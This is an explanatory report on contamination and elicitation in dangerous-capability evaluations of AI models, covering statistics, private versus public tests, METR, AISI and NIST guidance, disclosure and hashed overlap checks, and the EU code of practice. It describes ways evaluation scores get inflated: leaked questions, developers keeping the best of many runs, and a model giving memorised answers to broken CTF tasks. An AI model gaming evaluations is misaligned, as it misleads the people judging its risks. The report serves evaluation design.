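Here 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real gap. For accuracies of 55% and 45%, n is about 390, or 780 questions in all. Few danger tests are that large. With 20 overlapping questions and 180 clean ones, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 33 points. Leaked answers raised Alder's score on the affected questions from 46% to 100%, and the developer would notice a gap that large. The developer would almost certainly miss a 10-point advantage from shared source papers, so finding "no significant difference" on a test of this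 size is weak evidence that the data is clean.

The comparison between the strict and permissive runs is easier, because both models answer the same questions. Only the questions on which they disagree matter. If the permissive model alone answers b questions correctly and the strict model alone answers c, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 200 questions, b = 30 and c = 10, the gap is 10 points and the standard error is 3.1 points. Two separate sets of 200 questions would give a standard error of 5 points, so the same gap could more easily be due to chance.

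All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, and questions about one protocol usually aren't. If each protocol has m questions whose results have a correlation of r, the effective number of questions is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Alder's 200 questions come from 40 protocols, five from each. If r is 0.3, they provide about as much information as 91 independent questions, each from a different protocol, and the standard error grows from 3.5 points to 5.2. Asking the model the same question several times reduces the effect of chance on its answers, but not on which questions are in the test.

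### Who should hold the test?

A public test is free to use, but a private one can be expensive because experts have to write the questions, answer them to set a baseline, and replace them when they become too easy. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, reports from work at AISI that automatic scoring commonly takes hundreds of questions. An outside body can spread the cost over many developers and test all their models on the same questions.

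Public tests lose their usefulness faster than private ones because their questions end up in web text, synthetic exercises and eventually the next model's pretraining data. A private test avoids most of this, but it still becomes less useful as models approach the maximum score, and each use carries some risk of exposing the questions. For a closed model, the evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. With an open-weight model, the developer can give the evaluator the weights before release, so the questions never leave the evaluator's machines.

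A developer that holds its own private test may also be tempted to look at the model's wrong answers and adjust the training data to fix them. An outside body can prevent this by holding the test and reporting only a total score. The developer could still submit many versions of the model and keep the best, so the outside body should limit submissions.

The disadvantage of a private test is that fewer people can check the questions, so mistakes may survive for years. NIST suggests publishing transcripts, or data on a representative subset of tasks, while keeping the held-out questions private. It gives the example of SWE-bench, a programming test whose public logs let outsiders work out how much a newly discovered loophole had affected the leaderboard. For a dangerous capability test, the published subset would have to be harmless, and the custodian should retire those questions after publishing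 them.

AISI argues that government evaluators can assess national security risks using their own expertise and information, which private testers lack. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which runs volunteered models on data their developers haven't seen, in a closed environment meant to prevent contamination. The first three tasks NIST announced are in image analysis. The same arrangement could work for biology or cybersecurity, though someone would also have to do the elicitation training, either inside the closed environment or before handing over the model.

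### Where the published guidance differs

In their published advice on elicitation, METR and the AI Security Institute (AISI) agree that evaluators should not tune a model on the questions that produce the final score, but they differ on fine-tuning. Because an attacker might modify the model, METR's guidelines require at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent, followed by further work on a development set. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts, tools, choosing among several answers, and agent software, but not fine-tuning. It cites research in which such methods improved results as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. These methods are therefore worth using in both runs, but they can't replace domain training on an open-weight model.

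The AI Security Institute puts more weight on experimental design, while METR puts more on reading the transcripts and explaining each failure. The Institute's checklist includes a suitable baseline, a pilot study and protection against data leakage, and its researchers report failed attempts as well as successful ones. METR describes its guidelines as informed guesses, and it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by its own method when it published them.

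METR's evaluators examine the failures on the final test and repair the spurious ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science instead uses the evaluation set only for the final score, after tuning is over, and refers readers to the British protocol for details. The two rules are compatible if the developer lists the permitted repairs when locking the test.

METR's guidance on memorisation is more specific. Models should not train on solutions to the test tasks, and developers should filter out documents that may contain them. If a model still seems to have memorised a task, evaluators need direct evidence before they exclude the task, such as long verbatim quotations or a correct answer reached through nonsensical reasoning. An unusually high score is not enough, because it could reflect a real capability rather than contamination.

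METR's filter works well for software tasks, where solutions are recognisable. In biology, a "document that may contain a task solution" could be any paper on growing yeast, and removing all such papers would produce only the strict run, the one trained without them. None of this guidance covers training a second time with those papers put back.

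## What must be disclosed for outsiders to judge the score?

A reader cannot tell from a published score of 46% whether the developer kept the test out of the training data, let part of it leak in, or removed too much related material. To find out, the reader needs five more pieces of information.

| What to disclose | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Training sources: the type, origin, size and date of each dataset | Too high if the data favours the test's own sources, too low if it lacks material an attacker would use |
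| Exclusion rule, and how much it removed | Too high if a narrow rule missed paraphrases, too low if a broad one removed useful papers |
| Measured overlap for each test, with copies, paraphrases and shared sources counted separately | Too high, by an amount the reader can limit |
| Scores with and without the overlapping items, before and after elicitation training | Too high because of overlap, or too low because the developer dropped the easier items |
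| How often the developer ran the test, and what it changed between runs | Too high because it kept the best of many versions |

An overlap figure is useful even on its own. Suppose the developer of an imaginary model, Ginkgo, reports that it answered 92 of 200 test questions correctly (46%) and that 20 of the questions were also in its elicitation training data. At worst, Ginkgo answered all 20 from memory and got 72 of the other 180 right, which is 40%. Without the overlap, it would have scored between 40% and 46%, provided that the 20 questions are no harder than the rest and that training on them didn't help with the rest. If experts average 50%, Ginkgo scores below them either way. If they average 43%, the reader also needs Ginkgo's scores with and without those 20 questions.

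Reports can easily omit the number of test runs, which is hard to reconstruct later. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to record every setting they tried or discarded, and to label each log as a debugging, development or final run. A reviewer with those logs could count how often the developer used the final test.

Readers also need to know which score would have changed the decision. METR suggests that developers share concrete thresholds with the public or with outside reviewers before running the tests that depend on them.

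### How many developers reported overlap

In 2024, few developers disclosed any of this. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the flagship models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. A model passed if its training data was public, or if the developer had published overlap figures for its tests and clearly explained the method.

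Of the nine models that passed, four had open training data (Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2). The developers of the other five (GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Palmyra X V3 and Apple Intelligence) had published an analysis or described how they filtered out test material. The researchers contacted the developers of the remaining 21 models and obtained new information about three.

The pass mark was low because Zhang and colleagues did not grade the methods for measuring overlap, which they found inconsistent, opaque and often incomplete. A developer that searches only for exact copies can therefore report almost no overlap even when its training data is full of paraphrased test questions. Outsiders need to know the matching rule to interpret an overlap figure.

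They also give examples of what can go wrong when outsiders lack this information. OpenAI had reported no contamination in GPT-4's results on CodeForces programming problems, but someone outside the company then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. In cybersecurity, the research group Transluce found that Claude 3.5 "solved" broken CTF tasks by giving answers it had memorised.

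Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, and some developers now publish more. Beam would probably meet the study's standard, because the study accepted a clearly described filter as a report of zero overlap. The biology half of the gpt-oss study probably would not, because it names the datasets but doesn't describe a filter or report an overlap figure.

The study also covered only the models' own training. A model with clean pretraining data can still score higher because its elicitation training data overlaps with the test, so a dangerous capability test needs a separate overlap figure for each stage.

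### When the training data and the test are both secret

Zhang and colleagues want developers to publish overlap statistics, training data, or both whenever they report results on public tests. For a dangerous capability test, publishing the training data could help attackers, because assembling a good elicitation dataset is the part of their work that takes the most effort.

Publishing the test would spoil it for later models, and some of the questions may be hazardous. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends that evaluators describe how they made and validated such a dataset, perhaps with invented examples, and give more detail to trusted bodies than to the public. It also warns that developers can generate synthetic exercises from any part of a test that becomes public. Withholding only a few questions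 therefore gives little protection, so evaluators have to withhold a large share.

Most of the disclosure list is still safe to publish. An attacker would learn no biology from overlap counts, scores or the number of test runs. An attacker could use an itemised list of the most useful papers as a reading list, so the developer can describe its sources by type and size instead.

The overlap figure is hard to check when an outside body owns the test. The developer has the training data and the owner has the questions, so neither can search for overlap alone. There are three main ways to solve this.

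**A trusted reviewer sees both the training data and the test.** The reviewer can run every kind of search and read the doubtful pairs, so this is the only one of the three options that can reliably find paraphrases and source papers. How well it works depends on how much the reviewer receives and may publish. METR reviewed the gpt-oss study under a nondisclosure agreement, received a description of the training data and needed OpenAI's approval for its published account. A reviewer can use a description to suggest better training data, but not to search for copies. Even a reviewer with full access can miss a dataset that the developer forgot to hand over. The training data or the test could also leak from the reviewer's computers.

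**The two sides compare hashed text.** Identical texts always get identical hash codes, so the two sides can look for matches without showing each other the texts. The comparison could work like this:

1. The developer and the test owner agree on spacing, capitals and punctuation, then cut their texts into runs of 13 words.
2. Each side turns its runs into codes, using a secret key that both of them know.
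3. Both send their codes to a third party that doesn't have the key.
4. The third party counts the matches for each test question and reports the totals.

The key is necessary because the runs overlap. Without it, anyone who had the list of codes and guessed one run of a question could work out the next. They would try every word in the dictionary as the last word of the new run, check which code was on the list, and repeat this until they had the whole question. Cryptographers have also developed methods, called private set intersection, that need no third party.

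Hashing has the same weaknesses as any search for exact runs of words, and nobody can read the texts to correct false matches. The third party also cannot tell whether the developer submitted all of its training data.

Comparing embeddings instead of hashes would catch more paraphrases, but embeddings reveal a good deal about the texts they come from.

If the test owner has the weights and runs the model privately, the questions stay secret, but the owner gets only a score, not a check for overlap between the training data and the test. If the developer trained on the papers behind the questions, the owner sees only that the model did well. The owner also can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or poor elicitation training. And the owner has to guard a version of the model that may be more dangerous than the one the developer plans to release.

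Sending the questions to the developer's servers avoids that last problem but reveals them to the developer. Zhang and colleagues list stored test questions as one source of overlap, because a developer may later train on them.

These methods work best together. A reviewer can usually search an elicitation dataset thoroughly because it is small. Pretraining data is too large and commercially valuable to hand over, so hashing is more practical there. A private run on new questions can then show whether the model scores similarly on them.

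Another proposal, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), calls for publishing benchmarks in an encoded form that models can answer but can't learn from, and that nobody can turn back into the original text. If this worked, outsiders could run the test without spoiling it. A developer could still train on the papers behind the questions.

### The European code of practice

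The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It requires evaluations to have internal validity, meaning that results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting. The glossary lists ways to demonstrate this, including "preventing use of test data in training" by separating training and test sets and paying attention to canary strings. These are only examples, so a developer could instead cite large samples and repeated runs, and never measure the overlap between training and test data.

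The chapter is more demanding about elicitation. It requires developers to match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers, and it names fine-tuning as one way to bring out a model's capabilities. Developers must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains how they elicited the model, how they ran and scored the tests, and how the results compare with human baselines where these exist. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

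The chapter also requires that evaluation teams, including independent outside ones, receive relevant training data and test sets "as appropriate". It bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without permission. The public gets much less than the AI Office does, only a summary where one is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. The developer can remove sensitive material from that summary.

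Fine-tuned versions count as versions of the same model under the glossary, so the rules can cover a model after elicitation training. But neither the reporting measures nor the appendix on evaluations requires a list of elicitation datasets, an exclusion rule or an overlap figure. A developer could therefore explain "how the model was elicited" without giving any of these details.

Contamination could also weaken the provision of the code that lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin. If leaked questions had inflated the reference model's score, as they did for Elm's rival, a more capable new model could meet that condition. The code requires a safety margin for measurement errors and missing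 information about the reference model, but doesn't specify its size.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and others must show this in other ways. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, which can include requests for information, access to models and recalls. A recall would do little about weights people have already downloaded.

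The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Google and Mistral, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Thinking Machines, Reflection and Z.AI are not on the list, although new signatures can take time to appear. Several of the open-weight developers discussed earlier have therefore not committed to the code's rules on elicitation.

### NIST's guidance

In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The guide is voluntary and covers automated benchmark tests. NIST expects to publish voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

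The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its guidance on the NIST draft, which calls elicitation "performance optimisation". The Network tells evaluators to consider contamination when they choose a benchmark, because a system trained on the benchmark's contents or format may score higher than it would on unseen data. It suggests keeping the questions or answers private to reduce the risk, but it doesn't require a measurement of how much the training data overlaps with the benchmark.

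Its advice on elicitation covers prompts, sampling settings, reasoning effort, the service that runs the model, and safeguards, but not fine-tuning. An evaluator could therefore follow that advice closely and document every prompt given to a fine-tuned model without reporting what the model was trained on.
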